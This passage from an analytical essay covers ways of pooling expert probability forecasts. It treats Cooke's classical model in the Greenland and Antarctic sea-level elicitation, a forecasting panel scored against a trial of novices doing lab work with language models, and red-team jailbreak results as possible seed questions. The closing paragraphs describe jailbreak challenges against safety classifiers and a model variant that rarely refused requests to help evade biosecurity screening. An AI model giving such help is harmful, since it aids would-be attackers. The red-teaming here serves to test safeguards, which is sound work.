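| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.111 | 0.350 |

Most of the geometric mean's advantage disappears once both averages are extremised. It seems to have done better on these questions mainly by giving more extreme forecasts, which helped because the forecasters as a group were underconfident. The extremising powers, about 1.6 for both averages, were chosen in hindsight because they worked best on these same questions. Metaculus forecasts were much less underconfident after 2020, so a power that suited the early questions could make later forecasts too extreme.

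### Whether this carries over to rare catastrophes

About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", and forecasts in the data could only range from 1% to 99%. The data therefore cannot show how to combine a forecast of 0.01% with one of 10%.

When two experts disagree that much about an event, the better average depends on how often such events happen. The arithmetic mean scores better under the Brier score if they happen more than about 2.7% of the time, and under the logarithmic score if they happen more than about 1.7% of the time. An analyst could learn a good deal about that rate from sixty resolved questions of this kind. If the rate were 5%, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the sixty events happened, compared with 18% if the rate were 0.33%. Nobody can run this test on AI catastrophes, but analysts could run it on other rare events.

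Extremising is riskier still, because it assumes that an expert without evidence would say 50%. If the experts who say 0.01% and 10% both started at 50% and have separate evidence, squaring the pooled odds gives the right answer, about 0.001%. But if they both started at 0.01%, the first expert has no evidence and the second has strong evidence of danger, so the right answer is 10%. The right answers differ by a factor of about 9,000, even though the forecasts are the same.

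An analyst can choose the starting point from which to extremise forecasts. On Metaculus, pushing forecasts away from the 36% base rate improved the logarithmic score to 0.340. An unprecedented catastrophe has no such base rate, and experts may disagree about the starting point as much as about the evidence.

The geometric mean of odds also gives great influence to forecasts near zero. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.1% and the arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 0.9%. The tenth expert may have strong evidence, or may have used a model that leaves out the most likely route to disaster. Defenders of the geometric mean reply that the arithmetic mean gives too much influence to high forecasts. If the tenth expert says 99% instead, the arithmetic mean is 10.8% and the geometric mean is 2.5%.

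A single 0% would make the geometric mean zero, so Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, on the grounds that the respondents meant "almost certain". A respondent who wrote 99.9% then counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. Replacing a single 0% with 0.01% instead of 1% would have lowered the pooled odds for that step by about 10%.

### Rival hypotheses or noisy readings

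The main objection to averaging odds appears in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay. Suppose one expert has a roughly correct model and the others add nothing useful, but nobody can tell which expert is right. The forecasts are then rival hypotheses about the true probability. If 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be correct, the expected loss from a $100 billion catastrophe is half of $10 million plus half of $10 billion, or about $5 billion a year. The arithmetic mean gives this figure, and the geometric mean understates it by a factor of 15.

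Anyone who takes this view also has to expect the estimate to change over time. A decade without a catastrophe would be much more likely if the annual risk were 0.01% than if it were 10%. After such a decade, the chance that 10% is right would have fallen from 50% to 26%, and the pooled annual risk from 5% to 2.6%. Over 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the average of the two experts' 50-year forecasts. A constant annual risk of 5% would give 92%.

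The reply is that the experts have seen much the same evidence and read it with different errors. If $p^*$ is the probability that the evidence supports, then

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is expert $i$'s error. If the errors are independent and average zero on this scale, the mean of the log odds approaches the right value as the panel grows. An arithmetic mean of small probabilities stays too high, because overestimating a risk tenfold adds more to it than underestimating the risk tenfold takes away.

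A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* used a simulation to argue for averaging log odds. The simulated experts all follow the same stream of evidence, but some stop watching earlier. Their forecasts are all well calibrated, and the more extreme ones tend to come from experts who have seen more evidence. Averaging log odds outperformed averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

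That simulation starts at 50%, so any forecast near zero reflects a lot of evidence. Forecasts of rare events can be near zero without much evidence. In the essay's example, two experts forecast the chance that 20 coin flips will produce a particular sequence. One says about one in a million, as anybody would for a fair coin, and the other says 10%. The expert who says 10% is the one claiming special knowledge. An AI expert who says 0.01% may have studied the danger and found strong reasons for reassurance, or may simply regard catastrophes as rare.

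Even if the forecasts are noisy readings, the geometric mean is too low for calculating expected loss unless the panel is large enough to remove nearly all the error. Suppose the pooled odds of 1 to 300 have a 90% range that extends a factor of ten in either direction. Averaging over that uncertainty raises the probability from 0.33% to about 0.8%. Adding experts would not reduce the errors they share, such as overlooking the same route of attack.

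Bates's survey gives some evidence about which view fits AI forecasts better. The arithmetic mean is 17.3% when each person's answers stay together and 9.7% when the computer mixes answers from different people. The two figures would be about equal if people had made unrelated errors on each step. Instead, respondents who gave high answers to some steps tended to give high answers to others, as they would if they held different overall views of AI. General optimism or pessimism could also be an error, but averaging log odds removes it only if optimists and pessimists are wrong by similar ratios. There is no particular reason to expect this of the survey's 42 respondents, who were volunteers from communities interested in AI risk.

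## Cooke's classical model and the ice-sheet elicitation

Analysts can rarely tell from a forecast alone whether the expert who gave it knows more than the others, but they can get some evidence by also asking questions whose answers they can check. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the 1980s, turns each expert's answers to these seed questions into a weight, then uses the weights in a linear pool. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used it in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level. In one of their comparisons, weighting experts by performance gave an expected rise about a third lower than weighting them equally.

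### The calibration score

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question, and analysts have traditionally used about ten such questions. The questions come from the experts' own field, but the experts must not know the answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food-borne illness, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 were positive for salmonella. The answer was 200.

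The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values lie below the 5th percentile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. The analyst counts the true values in each interval and calculates

$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of seed questions, $s_k$ the share of true values in interval $k$, and $p_k$ the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. $T$ is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $T$. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck.

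With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, and an expert with exactly those counts scores 1. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 has missed half of the true values with ranges meant to contain 90% of them. For that expert

$$T=40\left(0.5\ln\frac{0.25}{0.05}+0.5\ln\frac{0.25}{0.45}\right)\approx 20.4$$

and the score is about 0.00014. The table gives the scores for several other patterns.

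| Counts in the four intervals | True values outside the 90% range | $T$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0, 18, 2 | 2 | 27.7 | 0.000004 |

The expert in the last row has ranges that contain 18 of the 20 true values, as they should, but every median is too low. The calibration score therefore penalizes bias as well as overconfidence. It penalizes ranges that are too wide much less heavily. An expert whose ranges contain all 20 true values still scores 0.24.

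The score also depends on the number of questions. An expert whose four intervals each contain a quarter of the true values scores 0.043 with eight seed questions, 0.00014 with 20, and about seven in a billion with 40. More questions give stronger evidence of the same miscalibration, which lowers the expert's weight.

### The information score

Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so the classical model also measures how concentrated each expert's distributions are. For each seed question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains the true value and all the experts' percentiles, then extends it by 10% at each end. This is the background range. The analyst spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals and compares the result with an even spread over the whole background range:

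$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the fraction of the background range that interval $k$ takes up on question $i$.

If the background range runs from 0 to 100 and an expert's median is 50, a 90% range from 30 to 70 has an information score of 0.55. A range from 40 to 60 scores 1.15, and one from 48 to 52 scores 2.58. The last range is ten times narrower than the first, but its score is less than five times higher. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, call this measure "slow". This slowness is why information scores differ much less between experts than calibration scores do.

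The background can be uniform on an ordinary scale or a logarithmic one. Bamber and colleagues recommend the logarithmic scale for experts who reason in orders of magnitude, as experts on AI risk often do. Suppose the constructed panel's estimates of baseline risk, where each expert's 90% range spans a factor of 100, were answers to a seed question. On a logarithmic scale, A and D would both have an information score of 0.75. On an ordinary scale, A's score would be about 13 times D's because A gave lower numbers, so A's range covers only a tiny part of a background stretched by D's high estimates.

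### From two scores to a weight

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores if the calibration score $C$ reaches a cutoff $\alpha$, and is zero otherwise:

$$w_e\propto C_e\,I_e\ \text{ if } C_e\ge\alpha,\qquad w_e=0\ \text{ if } C_e<\alpha$$

Calibration dominates the product. In the table, the expert who missed four true values has a calibration score about 4,500 times that of the expert who missed ten. To earn the same weight, the second expert would need an information score higher by the same factor, which no realistic narrowing of ranges could achieve. Going from four misses to six divides the calibration score by six, and going from six to eight divides it by another 17. Small differences in the number of misses can therefore give one or two experts most of the weight even before the cutoff excludes anyone.

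The cutoff often concentrates the weights further. The analyst starts with a weighted pool of all the experts and scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then drops the expert with the lowest calibration score, recalculates the weights, and scores the new pool, repeating this until one expert remains. The analyst keeps the pool with the highest product of calibration and information. A pool of two well-calibrated experts often scores highest, because adding others widens its ranges.

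Some cutoff is also necessary to make the scoring rule strictly proper, which means that experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. Bamber and colleagues explain that the classical model's product has this property in the long run if experts below some positive cutoff get no weight. The theory does not determine the cutoff's level, so the analyst has to choose it.

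### Twenty glaciologists and sixteen seed questions

Bamber and colleagues held two-day workshops in early 2018, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine. The experts estimated snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, at four dates and under two warming scenarios. Warming levels off in 2100 at 2 °C above preindustrial temperatures in one scenario and at 5 °C in the other. The experts could discuss the questions as a group but answered them privately. Two experts misread what they were supposed to estimate, so the analysts left out their answers and scored the other 20 experts on 16 seed questions.

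The 20 experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in 70 million to 0.52, while their information scores ranged only from 0.95 to 2.44. The most informative expert had a calibration score of 0.000007. The best-calibrated expert was the least informative, but the product of that expert's two scores was about 27,000 times the most informative expert's product.

Eight experts, six from the American workshop and two from the European one, passed the cutoff of 0.01 that the analysts adopted.

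| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.09 | 1.51 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 3% |

The other twelve got no weight. Lowering the cutoff to zero would have given them only about 0.7% of the weight in total, because the products of their scores are so small.

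The optimisation gave a much higher cutoff of 0.399, which would have left only experts 3 and 14. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 instead so that both workshops would be represented. This barely lowered the pool's performance on the seed questions, where the product of its scores was 0.480 with eight experts and 0.491 with two. The product was only about 0.07 for the equally weighted pool of all 20 experts, which had a lower calibration score than the eight-expert pool (0.13 against 0.63) and wider ranges.

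When a few experts hold most of the weight, a misunderstanding by one of them also distorts the combined result more. Four participants had estimated all the ice that would flow into the sea. Some of that ice rests below sea level and already displaces seawater, so it does not raise the sea when it leaves the ice sheet. One of the four had a large weight, and Bamber and colleagues had to use an ice-sheet model to correct that expert's Antarctic figures.

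### Sea-level rise under performance and equal weights

With the eight experts weighted by performance, the median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 is 26 cm with 2 °C of warming and 51 cm with 5 °C. The 95th percentiles are 81 cm and 178 cm. These published figures include about 8 cm for the continuation of the 2000–2010 trend, which the figures below, also for 2100, leave out.

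| Pool | How the analysts combined the ice processes | 2 °C: median | 2 °C: 95th percentile | 5 °C: mean | 5 °C: median | 5 °C: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, performance weights | Total for each expert, then pool | 18 cm | 73 cm | 59 cm | 43 cm | 170 cm |
| Same eight experts, equal weights | Total for each expert, then pool | 17 cm | 75 cm | 63 cm | 46 cm | 179 cm |
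| Two experts, performance weights | Pool each process, then add | 24 cm | 64 cm | 56 cm | 51 cm | 130 cm |
| All 20 experts, equal weights | Pool each process, then add | 31 cm | 78 cm | 86 cm | 81 cm | 177 cm |

The weights make little difference among the eight experts who passed the cutoff. Expert 14 has ten times the weight of expert 6, but giving all eight equal weight raises the 95th percentile for 5 °C of warming by only 9 cm. Including the experts whom the classical model excluded makes a much larger difference. For the same warming, the equally weighted pool of all 20 has a median 59% higher and a 95th percentile 36% higher than the two-expert pool.

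The upper two rows are not directly comparable with the lower two. In the lower rows, the analysts pooled each process across experts and then treated the processes as independent, so a simulated total can mix different experts' estimates. This narrows the distribution of the total if experts who expect high losses from one ice sheet also expect them from another, but it does not change the mean. The analysts calculated each expert's total first only for the eight experts. Doing so for all 20 would probably have given a 95th percentile above 177 cm.

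In a pilot study with nine experts, the gap between equal and performance weights was even larger. For 3 °C of warming by 2100, equal weights gave a median of 58 cm and a 95th percentile of 112 cm. Performance weights, which left only two experts, gave 31 cm and 72 cm. The analysts mainly wanted to study how dependence between the ice sheets lengthens the upper tail, but its effect was smaller than the reduction from restricting the pool to well-calibrated experts.

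Performance weights do not always lower an estimate of risk, but they did in both of these studies because the experts with little or no weight tended to expect more melting. A city planning its sea defences would therefore want to know whether the experts who did poorly on the seed questions were also wrong about future melting.

### Tests on held-out questions

The earliest evidence for performance weights came from testing them on the same seed questions used to set them. On this in-sample test, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Dong and colleagues object that such a comparison favours the classical model, because it scores the pools by the product of calibration and information, which is the classical model's own formula, and because it uses questions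 to which the weights have already been fitted.

Cross-validation deals with the second problem by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the pools on the rest. Early attempts used different methods and gave mixed results. Cooke and colleagues applied a later procedure to the 49 panels described above, setting the weights with 80% of each panel's seed questions. They averaged the scores over all possible splits, of which a panel with ten questions has 45.

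Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about two in ten million. The ratio of the performance-weighted combined score to the other method's had a geometric mean of 1.63. The mean was 2.0 in panels where the best expert got all the weight and 1.4 in the others. Performance weights helped most when a panel contained at least one very well-calibrated expert. The mean ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 where it was not.

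The advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower distributions. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss of calibration given the gain in information, and 0.43 is close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average.

However, the held-out sets were too small to measure calibration well. The panels averaged about 12 seed questions, which leaves two or three for the test. If one of two true values lies outside the 90% range, the calibration score is still 0.19, while ten misses out of 20 would reduce it to 0.00014. The test therefore penalizes overconfidence only lightly, while still giving narrow ranges the full information score. The factor of 1.63 is good evidence that performance weights do better on the classical model's own measure, but weaker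 evidence that the tails of the resulting distributions are right.

The accuracy of point estimates provides a check that does not use that measure. On these 49 panels, the median of the equally weighted pool was more accurate than the average of the experts' medians. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights that vary from question to question reduced the typical error by about another 12%. This comparison was in-sample, so even 12% may overstate the gain.

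### How stable the weights are

An expert's weight can depend heavily on which seed questions are used. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the ice-sheet weights for each of the 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 seed questions, optimising the cutoff each time. Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one of these calculations, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the general method, but not any particular set of weights.

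The pool with a cutoff of 0.01 is steadier because it keeps more experts. When Bamber and colleagues removed the seed questions one at a time, its calibration score stayed between 0.29 and 0.66, and its distributions changed little compared with the differences between the experts. The separate workshops provide another check. With weights optimised for each workshop, the median for 5 °C of warming in 2100 was 48 cm for the American panel and 42 cm for the European one. For 2 °C, the medians were further apart, at 21 cm and 11 cm.

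More seed questions make the scores more reliable, as Williams (2020) notes in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. But they also take up more of the experts' time, and good questions are hard to find. In the ice-sheet study, agreeing on the best set of questions took longer than writing them.

### Scrambled panels

Even if performance weights do well on average, some of the differences between experts could be luck. An expert might do badly because they were tired, or well because the questions happened to suit them. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each seed question among the experts on a panel, so that every scrambled "expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels.

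If experts differed only by luck, the average calibration score in a real panel would exceed the 95th percentile of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. In the rest, some experts were consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

They also argue that equal weights could be as good as performance weights only if no such lasting differences existed, but this does not follow. Suppose one expert's estimates are always too high and another's are always too low by a similar amount. Scrambling would reveal these persistent faults, but an equally weighted pool of the two may still be better than either alone. The analyst also has to estimate each expert's skill from a dozen questions, and errors in those estimates can cancel the benefit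 of using them. The scrambling test shows that experts differ in skill, but only tests on new questions can show whether the weights make good use of those differences.

### When seed questions share a cause

The chi-square calculation assumes the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines what happens when they are not. Suppose ten of a panel's questions are about melting on different glaciers in the same unusually warm summer. An expert who did not expect the heat may underestimate the melting on all ten, and the classical model would count this single mistake as ten separate errors.

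In Calleo's simulations, perfectly calibrated experts should have scored below 0.05 about 5% of the time. When the seed questions were fairly strongly dependent, they did so 10% of the time with ten questions, 26% with 30 and 62% with 100. The highest rate in any setting was 68%. The rate rose with the number of questions because $T$ grew as if each one added new evidence. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 on Calleo's underlying scale, they can never provide more information than about 15 independent questions, however many are asked.

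The simplest correction replaces $N$ in the formula with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. Calleo estimated this number for three panels, one on political violence, one on terrorism and conflict, and one on oil markets and growth. Their 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the worked example were equivalent to 12 independent ones, the expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 would score 0.0065 instead of 0.00014, and the expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 would score 0.79 instead of 0.62. The ratio between their scores would fall from about 4,500 to about 120. The better-calibrated expert would still dominate the pool, but a third expert with an intermediate score would be less likely to receive almost no weight.

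Calleo also recalculated the weights in 45 published studies, assuming that dependence between the seed questions reduced their effective number to between 50% and 80% of the actual number. Depending on the assumed reduction, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. The weights in most studies therefore changed little, though the actual amount of dependence in these studies is unknown.

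When all the true values are higher than an expert predicted, the expert may be biased, or the quantities may all have been unusually high for the same reason. No correction formula can fully separate these explanations using one set of answers. Cross-validation can't either if the training and test questions share the same cause. For example, an expert who happened to guess right about the warm summer would do well on both sets.

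### Relevance and discarded experts

Seed questions that closely resemble the question of interest are more relevant to the decision than varied ones, but they are also more likely to share a cause, so they give less independent evidence. Calleo notes that earlier critics, including Clemen and Flandoli, found the weights sensitive to the choice of seeds.

The ice-sheet panel shows how much seed questions can differ from target questions. In an earlier elicitation, one seed question asked for the average gain or loss of ice on Iceland's main glaciers in 2009/2010. An expert may judge their uncertainty about such measurements well and still misjudge whether Antarctic ice cliffs will collapse at 5 °C of warming. Bamber and colleagues reply that the seeds are meant to identify people who can quantify their uncertainty in the field, an ability that neither specialist knowledge nor a high reputation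 guarantees. The scrambling test supports them to the extent that this ability carried over from one seed question to another. No test has yet shown that it carries over to events a century away. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation might not extend to the quantities of interest if something particular to the seed questions caused the differences in performance.

Twelve glaciologists had no influence on the result, even if Kurowicka and colleagues are right to insist that the classical model uses the calibration score only to measure how well an expert's distributions fit the data, and not to reject experts as a hypothesis test would. The better defence of discarding them is that they were badly calibrated. Eleven of them had calibration scores below 0.001, and including them makes the pool's 90% ranges roughly twice as wide as the optimised pool's.

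The drawback of giving an expert zero weight is that their estimate no longer sets a minimum for the pooled probability of an extreme outcome. If only that expert thought of a particular route to disaster, the pooled distribution leaves it out, however well the other experts did on the seed questions.

The constructed panel shows how much can depend on the seed results. Suppose its four experts are equally informative and miss two, four, six and eight of 20 true values, with the scores in the table above. Their weights are then 58%, 36%, 6% and 0.3%. If A does best, followed by B, C and D, the mean risk removed is 0.019% a year and the chance that the residual risk exceeds 1% is 0.25%. If the order is reversed, the figures are 0.36% and 26%. Equal weights give 0.17% and 11%. A few answers to seed questions, which aren't about the safeguard itself, could therefore change its estimated benefit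 nineteenfold and determine whether it is approved by a regulator who wants 95% confidence that the residual risk is no more than 1%.

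## An AI biorisk panel scored against a laboratory trial

Researchers on AI risk have far fewer seed questions than researchers on ice sheets, who can draw them from decades of measurements. In 2025, however, the Forecasting Research Institute scored a panel against a closely related experiment. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work with and without language models. The same 77 people also forecast the risk of a large outbreak, which made it possible to check whether those who best predicted the trial estimated the risk differently from the others.

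Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks in building a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%).

Most of the panel had expected more success, especially with language models.

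| Median forecast of the share completing all three tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. When Parry and colleagues resampled the panel, the three groups kept this order more than 75% of the time, but the differences between them were not statistically significant.

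### Scores on twelve questions

Parry and colleagues ranked the respondents by their S-scores on 12 questions with known answers. The S-score, also called pinball loss, is a scoring rule for forecasts in the form of percentiles. If a respondent gives the value $q$ for the quantile at level $p$, and the true answer is $x$, the score for that quantile is

$$S_p(q,x)=\begin{cases}p\,(x-q) & \text{if } x\ge q\\ (1-p)(q-x) & \text{if } x<q\end{cases}$$

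Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. Jose and Winkler (2009) show in *Evaluating quantile assessments* that linear rules like this one reward people for stating percentiles honestly, whereas scoring rules designed for probabilities give them the wrong incentives.

Suppose two respondents both give a median of 20% for the success rate with language models, but one has a much wider 90% range. Adding up the scores for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles gives these totals:

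| 90% range | Score if the answer is 5.2% | Score if the answer is 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% to 25% | 17.7 | 1.5 |
| 2% to 60% | 10.3 | 3.9 |

The narrow range does better if the answer is between about 12.6% and 27.4%, and worse outside that interval. Cooke's calibration and information scores similarly balance narrowness against accuracy, but the calibration score depends on the pattern of answers across all questions, whereas the S-score scores each question separately. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) argues that scoring rules for individual variables are generally unfit for evaluating or combining experts. For example, a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same score whether the coin lands heads half the time or every time. Nane and Cooke, in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, similarly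 distinguish between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality.

S-scores also depend on the size of the numbers. A median of 40% is penalized 17.4 points when the answer is 5.2%. A median of 1% is penalized only half a point when the answer is 0.01%, although it is wrong by a factor of 100. One remedy is to rank forecasters on each question and average the ranks, as *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does for a different forecasting study. This stops the questions with the largest numbers from dominating the overall result.

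The best-scoring 20% of the panel consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Some of them may have scored well by luck, because so few novices succeeded. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If the true success rate with language models had been 10%, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that four or fewer of the 77 succeeded. The result is therefore strong evidence against a forecast of 40%, but only weak evidence for a forecast of 5% over one of 10%.

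The 12 questions also give less evidence than 12 independent ones would because, as Calleo explains, answers from a single trial share causes. Anyone who expected novices to struggle would probably have done well on many of the questions. Because most respondents overestimated the main results, choosing the best scorers largely meant choosing people who had given low numbers.

### The best scorers' outbreak forecasts

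The outbreak question was about the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.

| Group | 25th percentile of forecasts | Median | 75th percentile of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 0.005% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Best 15 on the trial | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.725% |

The best scorers' median is 40% lower, a small difference given that the middle half of the whole panel's estimates spans a factor of 200. The best scorers disagreed nearly as much among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates spanning a factor of 73.

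Their median is also very imprecise. In a sample of 15, the 4th and 12th ranked answers bound a 95% confidence interval for the median. They also roughly bound the middle half of the answers, so the interval runs from about 0.01% to about 0.7%. A different set of equally good forecasters could easily have had a median above the full panel's.

Parry and colleagues selected top scorers instead of using the classical model. They calculated no calibration or information scores, gave the 15 equal influence and the other 62 none, and took a median instead of a linear pool. They call the 20% cutoff arbitrary, but they chose it after trying others because it kept the group reasonably large while its forecasts still differed notably from the full panel's. Because they chose the cutoff partly to make the two groups differ, it is a poor basis for measuring how much they differ, although the difference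 in outbreak risk was small anyway.

On this panel, selecting people by their trial forecasts would therefore have left the typical estimate of outbreak risk much the same. The quartiles don't show the highest forecasts, though, so performance weights might still have changed the expected loss substantially. If one of the 15 had said 20%, that answer alone would have contributed 1.3 percentage points to the group's mean, seven times the group's median. If all the people with very high forecasts were among the other 62, selection could have greatly reduced the mean. The classical model might also have given most of the weight to one or two respondents, whose forecasts could be anywhere in the range.

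The panel's answers to another question help explain why accuracy on the trial mattered so little. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. The median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a fivefold difference in novices' success only about doubles the risk, disagreement about the trial cannot explain much of a 200-fold disagreement about outbreaks. Most of that disagreement is probably about things the trial did not test, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

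### From novices to determined attackers

The language models in the trial had no safety classifiers switched on, so the result bears on the baseline risk, not on how well safeguards work. A researcher who helped run the trial notes in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that it covered only one kind of threat, novices learning laboratory skills. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run. Nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

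Forecasters predicting the trial had to estimate how often ordinary volunteers would succeed, whereas judging a safeguard requires estimating how well the most capable attackers will do after they have studied it. A classifier may stop 499 of 500 attackers and then fail against all of them once the one who got through publishes the method. A forecaster who estimates averages well may have no particular insight into that kind of failure.

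Some skill does carry over between subjects, since the superforecasters earned their reputations on other questions and did best here. But the Forecasting Research Institute's own earlier tournament gives reason for doubt. In 2022 the institute collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters on short-term questions and on existential risks. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

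The tournament also suggests that the choice of seed questions can decide which group gets more weight. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the eventual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. An analyst who used those benchmark questions as seeds would favour the domain experts, because people who expected a lot from AI did better on them. Using the laboratory trial, where people who expected little did better, would favour the superforecasters.

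Low forecasts often score well for reasons unrelated to insight. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about improbable events that didn't happen. Someone who gives low probabilities to everything will score well on such questions and will also give a low estimate of catastrophic risk.

The ranking from the trial may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A respondent who forecast a high success rate because they assumed the models would give sound advice was wrong about 2025, but could be right about a repeat of the trial. The respondents have already forecast the success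 rate with language models in a repeat, and their median forecasts were 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. Ranking them on the first trial and scoring them on the second would test lasting skill better than the first trial alone.

### Seed questions closer to a safeguard

Developers and outside testers regularly attack safeguards and record the results. An analyst can use these results as seed questions if experts forecast them before they are known. The classical model works with percentiles, so the answer to each question should be a quantity, such as a number of hours or a share of attacks, rather than yes or no.

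Classifier tests are the easiest source of questions for scoring experts. Anthropic found that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for harmful content, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Before the next test, an analyst could ask each expert for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the share of jailbreaks that will succeed.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, come closer to real attacks because participants choose their own methods. Anthropic invited people to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype of the same classifiers, meaning a technique that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden queries. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it without success. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that a participant did find one in a February 2025 public challenge on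 a later demonstration version. Experts could have forecast how many hours each challenge would take to produce its first universal jailbreak, or how many queries the best participant would get answered. The answer depends on the incentives as well as the safeguard, so the question should state the reward and the time limit. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, which may attract more skilled people even if the safeguards stay the same.

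Pending red-team exercises can also produce surprises. In October 2026, SecureBio tested an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its separate biological classifiers switched off. Earlier models tested this way had usually refused requests for help with evading screening, but this variant rarely did (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. An expert who simply extrapolated from earlier models would have been badly wrong about the first variant, though wide ranges might have prevented this.

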